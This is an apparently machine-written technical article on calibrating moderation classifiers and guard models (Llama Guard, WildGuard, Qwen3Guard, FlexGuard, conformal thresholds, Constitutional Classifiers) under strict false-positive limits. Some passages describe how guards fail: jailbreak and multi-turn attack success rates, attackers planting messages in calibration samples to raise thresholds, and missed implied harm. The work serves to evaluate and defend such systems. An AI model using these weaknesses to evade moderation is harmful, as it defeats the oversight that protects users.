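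### Reweighting and logit adjustment

Developers can also give the existing rare examples more influence by reweighting, which multiplies the error on each one by a chosen factor. With a factor of 10, it would take about 620 harmless texts instead of 62 to cancel one rare example in the two-dimensional case, so the second weight could grow. But this is equivalent to adding copies of the same examples, which provides no new information. If the five known examples of a harm are all in English, reweighting makes the classifier fit those five more closely without giving it any information about the harm in Tamil.

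Some evidence suggests that balance in the training data matters more than the number of examples. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) compares balanced and imbalanced training for small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. In detecting spam emails, one type of classifier did worse overall with imbalanced data but often had high recall after balanced training. Spam is fairly easy to recognize, so the result may not apply to harms that depend on context.

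Logit adjustment corrects for differences in how much of the training data each category makes up. A category's logit is the number w·z + b, which σ or a similar function turns into a probability. One version of the method subtracts the logarithm of each category's share of the training data from its logit. If a common harm makes up 1% of the data and a rare one 0.01%, the rare harm's logit rises by ln(100), or about 4.6, relative to the common one's, which makes its odds against the common harm 100 times as high.

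This adjustment helps when a classifier keeps choosing a common category over a rare one that fits nearly as well. It can't separate categories whose weight vectors have collapsed together. It also doesn't help when a classifier scores each category separately, because adding a constant to every logit in a category has the same effect as lowering that category's threshold. In the two-dimensional example, the rare harm would still score below the harmless text. Applying the adjustment during training can do more because it changes the weights.

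These methods can work only if the embedding contains the necessary information. *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) shows cases in cell classification where it does and where it does not. For two rare cell types, a new linear classifier trained on the same embeddings beat the original scoring layer under all six training methods tested, so the embeddings held useful information that the original layer had not used. In another group of 116 rare cells, ordinary training identified 9 correctly, and a method designed for rare categories identified 7. The embeddings had placed these cells among other types, so changing how the scoring layer was trained could do little.

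Developers of moderation systems can run the same check by training a fresh linear classifier on a balanced sample of harmless texts and examples of one rare harm, then testing it on new examples. If it separates the two well, reweighting may be enough. If not, they probably need a better encoder, more context or more varied examples.

### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

All these methods require someone to know that the harm exists. Another option is to send a text for review if its embedding is far from every training example, harmful or harmless. In the two-dimensional example, the rare harm is 1.3 away from the harmless text and 2.1 from the common harm. A system trained only on texts near those two points could flag the rare harm as unusual, even though the classifier gives it a low score.

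Embeddings can reveal that prompts come from an unfamiliar source. Kumar, Smith and Yadav trained a logistic regression to tell their test prompts from their training prompts, and its AUROC was between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the test set. Two halves of the training data were indistinguishable, with an AUROC of 0.503. But that classifier was trained on examples from both sources, and a system monitoring live traffic has no examples from unfamiliar sources to train on.

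Most unfamiliar texts are harmless. If 2% of the harmless messages in the earlier stream of a million were unfamiliar, flagging them would give reviewers about 20,000 false alarms, twice as many as threshold A produces. A text whose harm depends on context may also lie so close to ordinary texts that it doesn't look unusual.

A rule based only on distance from harmful examples works in the opposite way. For their final test, AlDahoul and Zaki treated a prompt as safe if its average distance from the five nearest harmful training examples was at least 0.45. They adopted this rule because half of the test prompts were safe, a much larger share than in training. It classified about 85% of them correctly, but it lets through anything unfamiliar, including new kinds of harm.

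Once moderators have found a few cases of a new harm, they can quickly catch more by searching for similar embeddings. *Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation* (2025), which a TikTok engineer presented, describes a system that does this when a harmful trend appears. The system runs alongside the usual classifier, so moderators can act on the trend before developers have enough examples to retrain the classifier.

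## Open guard models at a one percent false positive rate

Developers can download a guard model instead of training their own classifier. Meta set the pattern in 2023 with Llama Guard, a language model that reads a prompt or an answer and replies "safe" or "unsafe". Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) describes guards in three sizes that cover four kinds of harm: sexually explicit content, dangerous content, harassment and hate speech. Its successor, *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), moderates images. Newer guards differ mainly in what they write before the verdict or instead of it.

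| Guard | Developer | Year | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Meta | 2024 | "Safe" or "unsafe" |
| ShieldGemma | Google | 2024 | "Yes" or "no" |
| WildGuard | Allen Institute for AI | 2024 | "Yes" or "no" |
| Aegis | Nvidia | 2024 | "Safe" or "unsafe" |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | 2025 | "Safe", "controversial" or "unsafe" |
| GuardReasoner | National University of Singapore | 2025 | Written reasoning, then a verdict |
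| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | 2025 | Written reasoning, then a verdict |
| FlexGuard | Hong Kong Polytechnic University and ByteDance | 2026 | Written reasoning, then a number from 0 to 100 |
| LeanGuard, ResponseGuard | Dongbin Na | 2026 | A score, with no text |

### Reading a score from one word

A guard that answers in words can still supply a score. Before a language model writes a word, it computes a logit for every word it could write next, and a higher logit makes a word more likely. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, give the usual formula for turning the logits of the two verdict words into a score:

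score = e^u / (e^u + e^s)

Here u is the logit of "unsafe" and s is the logit of "safe". The score depends only on the difference between them. It is 0.5 when they are equal and 0.95 when u is 3 higher than s. By default the guard outputs whichever word is more likely, which is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5.

An operator who sees only the word can't change that threshold. *TWGuard* (2026), which adapts a guard to Taiwanese usage, therefore recovers the score from the probability of Llama Guard's first output word. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a moderation platform with an adjustable threshold on the same probability. With Qwen3Guard, the operator must also decide whether "controversial" counts as harmful. Adding its probability to that of "unsafe" gives a different score, which needs its own threshold.

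### What F1 leaves out

Developers usually compare guards by F1 at the default threshold, on benchmarks where a large share of the items are harmful. If half of a benchmark is harmful, a guard that catches 82% of harmful items and flags 18% of harmless ones has an F1 of 82%. The same guard would raise 179,820 false alarms in the earlier stream of a million messages.

The operator would have to raise the threshold, and F1 does not show how much recall would remain. At the default threshold, the specially trained reasoning guard that Chegini and colleagues tested had a recall of 76.9% and flagged 15.3% of harmless items. At a false positive rate of 1%, its recall was only 13.8%.

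Two guards with nearly the same F1 can therefore have very different recall at a low false positive rate. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained LeanGuard, a small 395-million-parameter classifier, on the same examples as GuardReasoner but without the written reasoning. LeanGuard's average F1 was 82.9, compared with 82.05 for the smallest GuardReasoner. At a false positive rate of 1%, LeanGuard's recall was 44.8% and GuardReasoner's was 10.1%.

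A strict limit on false positives doesn't always reduce detection so much. *ExpGuard* (2026) presents a guard for finance, health care and law that caught 89.5% of harmful prompts in its main test and still caught 86.2% at a false positive rate of 1%.

### False alarms and misses on the same items

F1 also doesn't show which error a guard makes more often. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) ran guards and general-purpose language models on the same roughly 1,400 items, about 200 from each of seven public benchmarks. About half the items were harmful. The full set included jailbreak prompts, insults that avoid slurs, and harmless prompts that sound alarming. For the comparison with guards, Hu left out a benchmark of moral judgements, because content guards aren't meant to make those. Each guard used its default decision.

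| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six general-purpose models, average | 32.9% | 18.2% | 0.205 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 |
| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 |
| ShieldGemma | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 |
| Aegis | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 |

All four guards raised fewer false alarms than the average general-purpose model, but Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma missed far more harm. This is partly because ShieldGemma's policy covers only four categories of harm. It missed most of the harmful items from BeaverTails, a benchmark with 14 categories, many of them outside those four. A lower threshold may not recover those items, because little in ShieldGemma's training would have taught it to score them above harmless text. The figures for WildGuard and Aegis probably overstate their performance, since each guard's training data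 overlaps with one of the benchmarks.

None of the four models has a false positive rate of 1% or less on these items. At its rates on these items, Llama Guard 3 would catch 655 harmful messages in the stream of a million and raise about 48,000 false alarms. Ordinary traffic should produce fewer false alarms, because some of the harmless test items were chosen to provoke mistakes.

Which guard is better depends on the share of items that are harmful and on how bad each kind of error is. Llama Guard 3's false positive rate is 8.3 percentage points lower than WildGuard's, but its miss rate is 23.6 points higher. If half of all items are harmful, WildGuard is better unless a false alarm is nearly three times as bad as a miss. If only 0.1% are harmful, Llama Guard 3 is better unless a miss is more than 350 times as bad as a false alarm.

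The general-purpose models varied widely around their average. Across all seven benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54% of harmful ones. The models in the average are all open, have at most 32 billion parameters, and were released by early 2025, so the average is a weak guide to current models. OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, which Hu tested for reference, flagged 5.7% of harmless items and missed 24.9% of harmful ones, roughly similar to Llama Guard 3.

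A general-purpose model's false positive rate can also depend on trivial features of the prompt. Hu asked the models to answer (A) to flag an item or (B) to leave it alone. When Hu swapped the letters, OLMo-2-7B's false positive rate on the moral judgements rose from 3% to 73%. An operator has to set such a model's threshold again after any change to the prompt.

### Calibration without better recall

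To compute the calibration error in the table, Hu grouped decisions by the model's confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. An error of 0.155 means the two differ by 15.5 percentage points on average. All six general-purpose models were overconfident.

Hu corrected this with temperature scaling, which divides the difference between the two logits by a constant, T, fitted on labelled items. With T = 6, a difference of 6 becomes 1, and a score of 0.998 becomes 0.73. The best values of T ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and calibration error fell to between about a sixth and a third of its previous level.

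Temperature scaling keeps the items in the same order, so it doesn't change recall at a false positive rate of 1%. A model with low calibration error can also moderate poorly. OLMo-2-7B was among the best-calibrated general-purpose models, but it missed more than half of the harmful items.

*UniGuard* (2026) and *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) both treat calibration as something to build into a guard. *Safety Reconstructed* also counts wrong verdicts made with confidence above 90%. That count matters more than the average error under a strict false positive limit, because harmless items with very high scores force the threshold up. In that paper's tests, Qwen3Guard ranked items well but was confidently wrong much more often than the paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard.

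### Scores stuck at zero or one

This problem is most extreme in reasoning guards. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports that 99.8% of scores were at zero or one for a version of GuardReasoner that handles images as well as text. At a false positive rate of 1%, the model kept only about a tenth of its recall.

A simplified case shows why. Suppose a guard scores 80% of harmful items and 8% of harmless ones as 1, and everything else as 0. A threshold of 1 flags 8% of harmless items, and any higher threshold flags nothing. To reach a 1% false positive rate, the operator would have to flag a random one in eight of the items that score 1, which would reduce recall from 80% to 10%.

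Scores near 1 differ slightly, but the differences may mean little. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set gpt-oss-safeguard's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chatbot prompts, which put it within 0.00000001 of 1. Numerical noise decided some of the verdicts, and between 17% and 25% of test requests changed verdict between runs, so Karne had to run the guard three times and take the majority verdict.

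The likely cause is that the guard's verdict depends on the reasoning it has just generated. After several sentences arguing that a request is dangerous, "unsafe" is almost certain to come next, however weak the original evidence was. Chegini and colleagues observed this by stopping the reasoning after each word and asking for a verdict. On harmless items that the guards eventually flagged, the average probability of "unsafe" rose steadily as the reasoning went on.

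Running the guard several times and averaging its verdicts would still leave most items with an average at or near zero or one, because few verdicts change between runs. When Na had the guard redo its reasoning, only 2.5% of its verdicts on text changed, and 7.8% of those on images. Na takes this stability as a sign that the guard's verdict is usually fixed before it starts to reason. That interpretation is a little hard to reconcile with the rising probabilities that Chegini and colleagues found, although reasoning could make a guard more confident without often changing its verdict.

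ResponseGuard, Na's alternative, classifies content without generating text. It compares an embedding of the prompt, the answer and any image with two learned reference points for safe content and four for harmful content. Its F1 on harmful answers was 77.3, slightly above the reasoning guard's 76.6, and it took 68 milliseconds per verdict instead of 10 seconds. Its scores spread over the whole range, with a calibration error of 0.043, so an operator can adjust the threshold. Deferring the half of cases with the least confident scores reduced its error rate on the rest from 17.2% to 5.5%.

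An adjustable score does not guarantee good recall at a 1% false positive rate. Na reports recall at that rate for the reasoning guard but not for ResponseGuard, so the best evidence that guards without reasoning do better comes from LeanGuard and from Chegini and colleagues. ResponseGuard's default threshold is far too low for a strict false positive limit when the guard checks an answer after every sentence. It stopped 95% of harmful answers before they finished when tested this way, but it also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones. Each sentence gives the guard another chance to raise a false alarm, much as each extra category does.

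### Can a reasoning guard do better?

Na tested one family of reasoning guards, and the pattern has exceptions. Chegini and colleagues also had models check whether answers about Covid-19 were faithful to their source documents, and reasoning raised the recall of the open model QwQ-32B at a 1% false positive rate from 26.6% to 70.6%. With reasoning, the model wrongly flagged only 2.4% of faithful answers at the default threshold, so the threshold needed little change to reach 1%. Saturated scores do little harm when few harmless items score 1.

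Averaging the scores from runs with and without reasoning raised recall further, to 79.2%. Changing the prompt can also help. When Chegini and colleagues told QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain, its recall at a 1% false positive rate rose from 21.5% to 40.1% on one set of chatbot prompts. Even so, the models generally did better at this false positive rate without reasoning.

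FlexGuard addresses the problem more directly, because it reasons first and still gives a graded score. Ding and colleagues trained it to rate severity from 0 to 100, using a written guide that divides the scale into five levels from benign to extreme. An operator can set the threshold at 20 for strict moderation, 40 for moderate or 60 for loose. FlexGuard learns to score a death threat above a mild insult, while a guard trained only on "safe" and "unsafe" labels isn't taught to separate the two if both count as unsafe.

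The researchers tested this on 2,000 prompts with human severity ratings. FlexGuard's F1 was 84.0 under strict moderation and 78.3 under loose moderation. Qwen3Guard's fell from 83.0 to 67.1, even though the researchers chose a new threshold for it each time. Both scores fell partly because only a quarter of the prompts counted as harmful under the loose rules, compared with half under the strict ones, and F1 tends to fall when harmful items are rarer. But that applies equally to both guards, so FlexGuard's smaller decline is good evidence for training on severity.

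Ding and colleagues report F1 rather than recall at a fixed false positive rate, so their results aren't yet evidence about a 1% budget. A score that a model writes out can also be too coarse for setting a precise threshold. When Chegini and colleagues used the confidence that QwQ-32B stated in words, its recall at a 1% false positive rate was zero on several datasets. Similarly, if 3% of harmless prompts all get a severity of 60, no threshold on FlexGuard's scale can flag just 1% of them.

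### One threshold, two sets of prompts

A guard with well-spread scores still needs a threshold, and the right threshold depends on which harmless prompts the operator uses to set it. Karne measured this for four guards and three monitors that read a chatbot's internal activations, using WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two large public collections of conversations between people and chatbots. For each guard and monitor, Karne chose the threshold that flagged 1% of 10,000 WildChat prompts.

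The same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of the LMSYS prompts, so an operator who expected 10,000 false alarms per million harmless messages would have received 20,000 to 36,000. Chance can't explain the gap, since a sample of 10,000 estimates a rate of 1% to within about 0.2 percentage points. The collections differ in language, with about 46% of the WildChat prompts in English compared with 79% of the LMSYS prompts. In addition, 28% of the LMSYS prompts contained markers replacing personal information.

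Thresholds set on LMSYS instead were too strict for WildChat. The models flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of WildChat prompts, below the 1% allowed, and recall fell. Of 344 harmful requests in softened wording, WildGuard missed 177 at its WildChat threshold and 258 at its LMSYS threshold.

*UniGuard* is designed to make thresholds transfer better to new tasks. Its training penalizes miscalibrated confidence, and the guard then decides a case only if its confidence is above a threshold, passing the rest to a person or a stronger model. A threshold set on development data remained useful on unfamiliar tasks, such as checking the actions of AI agents. To hold the false positive rate at 1%, which is a stricter requirement, an operator still needs harmless examples from the new setting.

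### Seventy-one harmless instructions

Such examples can be hard to find. Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, studied guards that screen instructions to robots. The models that control these robots turn an instruction into movements and can't refuse it, so a guard may be the only check. The researchers took five kitchen tasks, such as turning on a stove, and added 51 harmful reasons for doing them. They worded each reason in three ways. In one example, the speaker hints that the cat should learn to stay off the stove, states that the hot surface will burn its paws, or says they want to burn the cat. The researchers also wrote a harmless counterpart for each reason.

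Karne and Balaji first used thresholds that flagged 1% of WildChat prompts. They then set new ones on 71 harmless robot instructions, so that each guard flagged exactly one of them. The results for Llama Guard 3 were as follows:

| Wording of the harm | AUROC | Missed at WildChat threshold | Missed at robot threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied | 0.84 | 94% | 73% |
| Stated as a fact | 0.98 | 67% | 16% |
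| Announced as the aim | 1.00 | 8% | 2% |

When the instruction stated the harm as a fact, the guard ranked it almost perfectly against the harmless counterparts, but the WildChat threshold missed two-thirds of cases. Resetting the threshold recovered most of the missed cases. When the harm was only implied, many harmful instructions scored below harmless ones (AUROC 0.84), and resetting the threshold still left 73% of the harmful instructions unflagged.

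The figures at the robot threshold are very uncertain because the sample has only 71 instructions. One flag in 71 is 1.4%, so the sample can't represent a rate of 1%. The standard 95% interval for that result runs from about 0.04% to 7.6%, so the guard's true false positive rate on robot instructions could be far below the budget or several times above it. With 15 flags in 1,500 instructions, the interval would run from about 0.6% to 1.6%.

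The threshold also depends almost entirely on the one or two harmless instructions with the highest scores. When the harm was stated as a fact, the robot carried out the task without a flag from Qwen3Guard in 85% of trials. Lowering the threshold until the guard flagged a second harmless instruction cut that to 19%.

Karne and Balaji estimated the uncertainty by drawing many samples of 71 from the original 71 instructions, with repeats allowed, and resetting the threshold each time. Any given instruction is absent from about 37% of samples, so the highest-scoring one is often missing and the threshold changes abruptly. Their 95% interval for Qwen3Guard's 85% runs from 5% to 98%. For Llama Guard 3 on implied harm, where 75% of trials went ahead unflagged, the interval runs from 55% to 87%, narrow enough to show that the guard misses most implied harm.

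The researchers blame the guards for missing implied harm, because human annotators recognized the intent in 82% of those instructions. But the annotators also saw harmful intent in 10% of the harmless counterparts, so they too would have exceeded a 1% false positive rate. The comparison is fairer when the guards are allowed about the same rate as the annotators. When Karne and Balaji let each guard flag 7 of the 71 harmless instructions (9.9%), WildGuard missed only 13% of trials with implied harm, about as good as the annotators. Llama Guard 3 still missed 62%.

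## ConformalGuard: a threshold with a statistical guarantee

A threshold that flags 1% of a sample of harmless items may flag more than 1% in use, even if the traffic never changes. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) tested this problem with a 5% limit in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*. They generated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 items, about half of them harmless, and for each dataset chose the lowest threshold that flagged at most 5% of the harmless items. Only about half of these thresholds had an actual false positive rate below 5%. The rate in a sample is about as likely to be below the actual rate as above it, and choosing the lowest threshold that meets the limit leaves no margin for error.

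ConformalGuard, an email-screening method by Bista and colleagues, adds a margin. It uses conformal prediction, a family of statistical techniques. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), these techniques need no assumptions about the model and few about the data.

### The highest recall within a limit

A false positive budget turns the choice of threshold into a problem that statisticians call the Neyman-Pearson formulation:

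maximize recall, subject to false positive rate ≤ α

Here α is the limit on the false positive rate, such as 1%. Lowering the threshold can raise recall and the false positive rate but never reduce them, so the solution is the lowest threshold that keeps the false positive rate within the limit.

Unlike Elkan's rule, this formulation needs no costs, and its threshold doesn't depend on the base rate. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) gives an example in which at most 5% of harmless items may be flagged, which leads to a threshold of 1.65 on a scale that extends beyond 1. If harmful items become twice as common as harmless ones, the threshold that minimizes total errors is 0.65, which flags 25.7% of harmless items, while a threshold of 1.65 still flags 5%.

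The difficulty is that the operator never sees the true false positive rate and has to work from a sample.

### From a sample to a threshold

The conformal method has four steps:

1. Freeze the classifier and score n harmless examples that it did not see in training.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Calculate k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up, and find the k-th lowest score.
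4. Flag a new item only if its score exceeds that one.

With 199 examples and a limit of 1%, k is 0.99 × 200, or 198, so at most one score in the sample lies above the cutoff. With 99 examples, k is 99, so the cutoff is the highest score. With 98 examples, k rounds up to 99, but there are only 98 scores, so no finite threshold qualifies.

The method works because a new harmless item from the same stream as the other 199 is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the order of scores. The system flags it only if it takes one of the top two places, which has a probability of 2/200, or 1%. Ties can only lower that probability.

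The argument requires the 200 items to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Random draws from one unchanging stream meet this condition. The limit on false alarms holds even if the classifier is badly calibrated or useless, but the method does not guarantee any level of recall. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) applied the method to Detoxify's toxicity scores with a 10% limit on false alarms, and the system caught 70% of toxic comments.

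One sample can also supply several thresholds. Bista and colleagues give each email a p-value, the share of the n + 1 scores (the sample's n and the email's own) that are at least as high as the email's. Emails with p-values above 0.10 go straight through, those between 0.01 and 0.10 go to an analyst, and those between 0.005 and 0.01 go to a specialist. The system automatically blocks the rest, though staff can reverse a block. On average, it blocks at most 0.5% of legitimate emails.

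### One operator, one sample

The 1% is an average over all the samples an operator might have drawn, but each operator has only one. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows that when scores have no ties, the true false positive rate follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution exactly, where ℓ is α(n + 1) rounded down. With 199 examples and a limit of 1%, the true rate exceeds 1% for about 41% of samples and exceeds 2% for about 9%. Even with 1,600 examples, it exceeds 1.5% for about 3% of samples. At 1.5%, the team in the earlier example, with 50,000 emails a day, would have 750 needless reviews a day instead of 500.

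The relative spread is roughly 1/√(nα), so stricter limits need larger samples. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 examples for most purposes, but they illustrate this with an error rate of 10%. The same relative precision at 1% requires about 10,000 examples.

An operator who wants a stronger guarantee than one that holds on average can use the rule that Tong and colleagues developed. It picks the lowest threshold for which the probability of exceeding the limit α is at most δ, for example 5%. Even the highest score in a sample of size n meets this condition only if (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, so the sample needs at least log δ / log(1 − α) examples.

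| Limit on false positives | Smallest sample, average guarantee | Smallest sample, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

The extra confidence lowers recall. With 2,000 harmless examples and a limit of 1%, an ordinary sample threshold may flag up to 20 of them and the conformal threshold up to 19. The rule with 95% confidence allows only 12.

### The email experiment

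Bista and colleagues tested conformal thresholds on 39,935 emails from four public collections. They reserved 2,000 legitimate emails to set the threshold and 7,991 emails, about half of them unwanted, for the final test. Most of the unwanted emails were spam, and 28.7% were phishing.

Three models scored the emails. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model, on part of the collection. They asked two older chat models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, for the probability that an email was phishing. For each model, they set a threshold in four ways, each aiming for a false positive rate of 1%. The first method chose a threshold for the raw scores on a separate validation set. The next two adjusted the scores on that set before choosing a threshold, one with temperature scaling and the other with isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases from scores to observed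 frequencies. The fourth was the conformal method.

| Model | How they set the threshold | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Raw, or temperature scaling | 0.8% | 99.6% |
| BERT | Isotonic regression | 1.3% | 99.7% |
| BERT | Conformal | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Any of the other three | 4.0% | 93.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Conformal | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | Any of the other three | 1.5% | 88.7% |
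| GPT-4o | Conformal | 0.1% | 56.4% |

Only the conformal method met the limit with all three models. At Claude's rate of 4.0%, the team with 50,000 emails a day would read about 2,000 legitimate ones. The other three methods gave identical results for the chat models because Claude's scores took only 11 different values and GPT-4o's only 10. Rescaling so few values doesn't change which emails lie above the cutoff.

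The table probably makes the conformal correction look more powerful than it is. Moving from 20 permitted flags to 19 can't cut the false-positive rate from 4.0% to 0.8%. Chance is also unlikely to explain the drop, because a threshold with a true rate of 4% would have flagged about 68 of the 1,705 legitimate validation emails, and the limit allowed 17. Ties are a likelier cause. If many emails share the cutoff score, flagging everything at or above it includes all of them, while the conformal rule excludes them. A raw threshold that excluded tied emails might have done nearly as well. With BERT, which produced 1,176 different scores, the raw threshold also met the limit.

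Bista and colleagues also drew smaller samples for BERT. The false positive rate averaged 0.6% with as few as 100 examples, but its standard deviation was 0.6 points, compared with 0.2 points for 1,000. They recommend using at least 1,000 legitimate emails and having people review everything until a new system has collected that many.

### Limiting missed harm instead

The same reasoning can limit misses. The operator scores n harmful examples, rounds α(n + 1) down to a whole number k, and flags everything that scores at or above the kth-lowest score. With 99 harmful examples and a miss limit of α = 10%, the cutoff is the tenth-lowest score. A new harmful item is equally likely to rank in any of the 100 places, and the system misses it only if it ranks in the lowest ten.

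A limit of 1% on misses requires at least 99 harmful examples, and each category needs its own set because a sample of insults doesn't show how recruitment messages score. At the base rate of threatening hate in OpenAI's traffic, annotators would have to read about 580,000 random prompts to find 99 examples. Active learning finds examples faster but undermines the guarantee. Examples chosen because the classifier scored them high are not exchangeable with the harm in live traffic, and they make the threshold too high. Grading harm by severity multiplies the number of examples needed, because the method in *HNPclassifier* (2026) requires separate held-out data for each level it protects.

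Tong and colleagues studied one such case, forecasting mass killings by states. Only 60 of their 6,365 observations preceded a mass killing, and the method reserves half of those for setting the threshold. With 30 examples, it cannot guarantee a miss rate below about 7% at 90% confidence. They suggest that a 20% limit might be reasonable for forecasters who can accept false alarms in up to 40% of the other cases.

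Any limit on misses leads to false alarms, and a poor classifier leads to many more of them. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021), a warning system that used a good score missed 5% of dangers and raised false alarms in 11% of safe cases. With a poor score, the limit on misses still held, but the system raised false alarms in 90% to 95% of safe cases.

*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) applies the idea to attackers who lead a chatbot towards a harmful answer over several turns. The system scores the conversation after each turn and stops it when the score crosses a threshold set using up to 416 malicious conversations. The guarantee held in tests with as few as 15 malicious conversations, although 15 can't support a limit below 1/16, or 6.25%.

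When the researchers allowed the system to stop 5% of harmless conversations, between 3.4% and 12.5% of attacks written by AI succeeded. Attacks written by people succeeded more often, with 19.8% succeeding against an ordinary chatbot and 47.2% against one instructed to be more compliant.

### When traffic changes

A threshold's guarantee no longer holds if the traffic has changed since the threshold was set. Bista and colleagues set BERT's threshold on legitimate emails from one collection, Enron, and tested it on another, SpamAssassin, where the false positive rate was 2.1% instead of 1%. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a threshold flagged none of 192 harmless replies from either of two AI models. On new kinds of harmless requests, it flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of the other's. A true rate of about 1.5% could produce zero flags in 192 by chance, but a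 rate of 7.8% would be very unlikely to.

The guarantee weakens gradually as harmless traffic changes. If no event's probability differs by more than ε between the old and new harmless traffic, the average false positive rate is at most α + ε, though operators rarely know ε. If ε is two percentage points, for example, a 1% limit becomes a 3% limit.

If they know how the mix has changed, they can reweight the sample. Suppose that 200 of 2,000 harmless examples are in Spanish, but 90% of new traffic is. Each Spanish example gets a weight of 9, and each of the others gets 0.11. This restores the guarantee if Spanish messages have not changed, but it makes the estimate much noisier. The effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares, which is only about 247 here.

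Angelopoulos and Bates suggest giving recent examples more weight when change is gradual. If each example counts 1% less than the next newer one, the effective size never exceeds 199 however many examples the operator collects, and 199 is barely enough for a 1% limit.

Collecting a fresh sample is simpler, and an operator must collect one anyway after any change to the classifier. But the emails a company has confirmed as legitimate are not a random sample. Many were included because the system cleared them, so their scores are low, and a threshold set on them would flag too many emails.

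### Attackers who adapt

Attackers can lower recall by disguising their messages, but this doesn't violate a limit on false positives, which applies only to harmless items. They can lower recall further by getting their own messages into the harmless sample. With 199 examples and a limit of 1%, two planted messages with very high scores are enough to raise the threshold to the lower of their two scores, and any attack that scores at or below that threshold gets through.

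A limit on misses is much more vulnerable, because attackers learn which messages get through and send more of them. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites studies in which the miss rates of deployed filters rose over months as attacks evolved. Zhang and colleagues set thresholds using ten attack strategies and tested those thresholds on three others. The guarantee held in most cases but not all.

One repair is to set the threshold using examples that the operator has altered to fool the classifier. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) finds that this makes predictions more reliable under attack. For a harm classifier, this method lowers the threshold and causes more false alarms, even when there is no attack. It also offers little assurance against attacks stronger than the ones the operator tried.

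### Tied scores

When many scores are tied, a limit can hold and still be useless. If scores are as saturated as those of the reasoning guard that Na tested, the conformal cutoff for a 1% limit can be 1, and the system then flags nothing.

GPT-4o's scores caused a milder form of the problem. Its threshold was the same for every limit tested between 0.1% and 1%, because the next lower threshold flagged 1.5% of legitimate emails. Averaging three runs gave finer scores and better recall but tripled the computation. Bista and colleagues also tried breaking ties at random, flagging only some of the emails that share a score. Recall rose from 56.4% to 80.0%, with an average false positive rate of 1.1%. But 17.2% of decisions then depended on a random number, so a sender could have one email blocked and an identical one delivered.

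Some guards return only a verdict, so there is no threshold to set. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, vary the guard's instructions instead. They generate many versions, measure each one's misses on a reserved set of attacks, and keep those whose miss rate is below the limit with high confidence. Of these, they choose the one that lets the most harmless requests through. Testing more versions requires more attacks, because it raises the chance that a version may pass by luck. Showing with 95% confidence that a version misses less than 5% of attacks requires at least 59 attacks, all of them caught, if only one version is tested, and 117 if 20 are tested.

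### Groups within the traffic

An overall limit can also allow large differences between groups. If 90% of harmless messages are in standard English and the rest are in a dialect, the system can flag 0.5% of the standard English messages and 5.5% of the dialect messages and still average 1%.

Angelopoulos and Bates describe the usual fix, which is to run the method separately for each group. This requires identifying each message's group and collecting a full sample for every group. At 1,000 examples each, separate thresholds for HaloGuard's 46 languages would need 46,000 harmless messages. *Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity* (2023) instead adds equal treatment of groups to the original problem as a second constraint, which can lower the best achievable recall but cannot raise it.

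Neither approach protects groups that nobody has defined. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes that an exact guarantee for every possible subgroup is impossible without assumptions about the data. Speakers of a dialect that the operator has never considered may face several times the stated rate of false alarms, and the overall rate will not show it.

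## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: thresholds in sequence

A strict limit on false alarms usually greatly reduces a classifier's recall, and a more accurate classifier may be too expensive to run on every message. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, handles this by running two classifiers in sequence, each with its own threshold. Its Constitutional Classifiers check for assistance with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and cut off Claude's answer if they detect it. Anthropic built them to withstand jailbreaks, which are requests worded so that a model gives answers it would normally refuse to give.

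### Training from a written list

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the original method. It starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of the content that the classifier should block and the content it should allow. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, and the allowed list includes explaining high-school chemistry. The researchers then train the classifiers in four steps:

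1. A language model without safety training writes requests for every category on both lists, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
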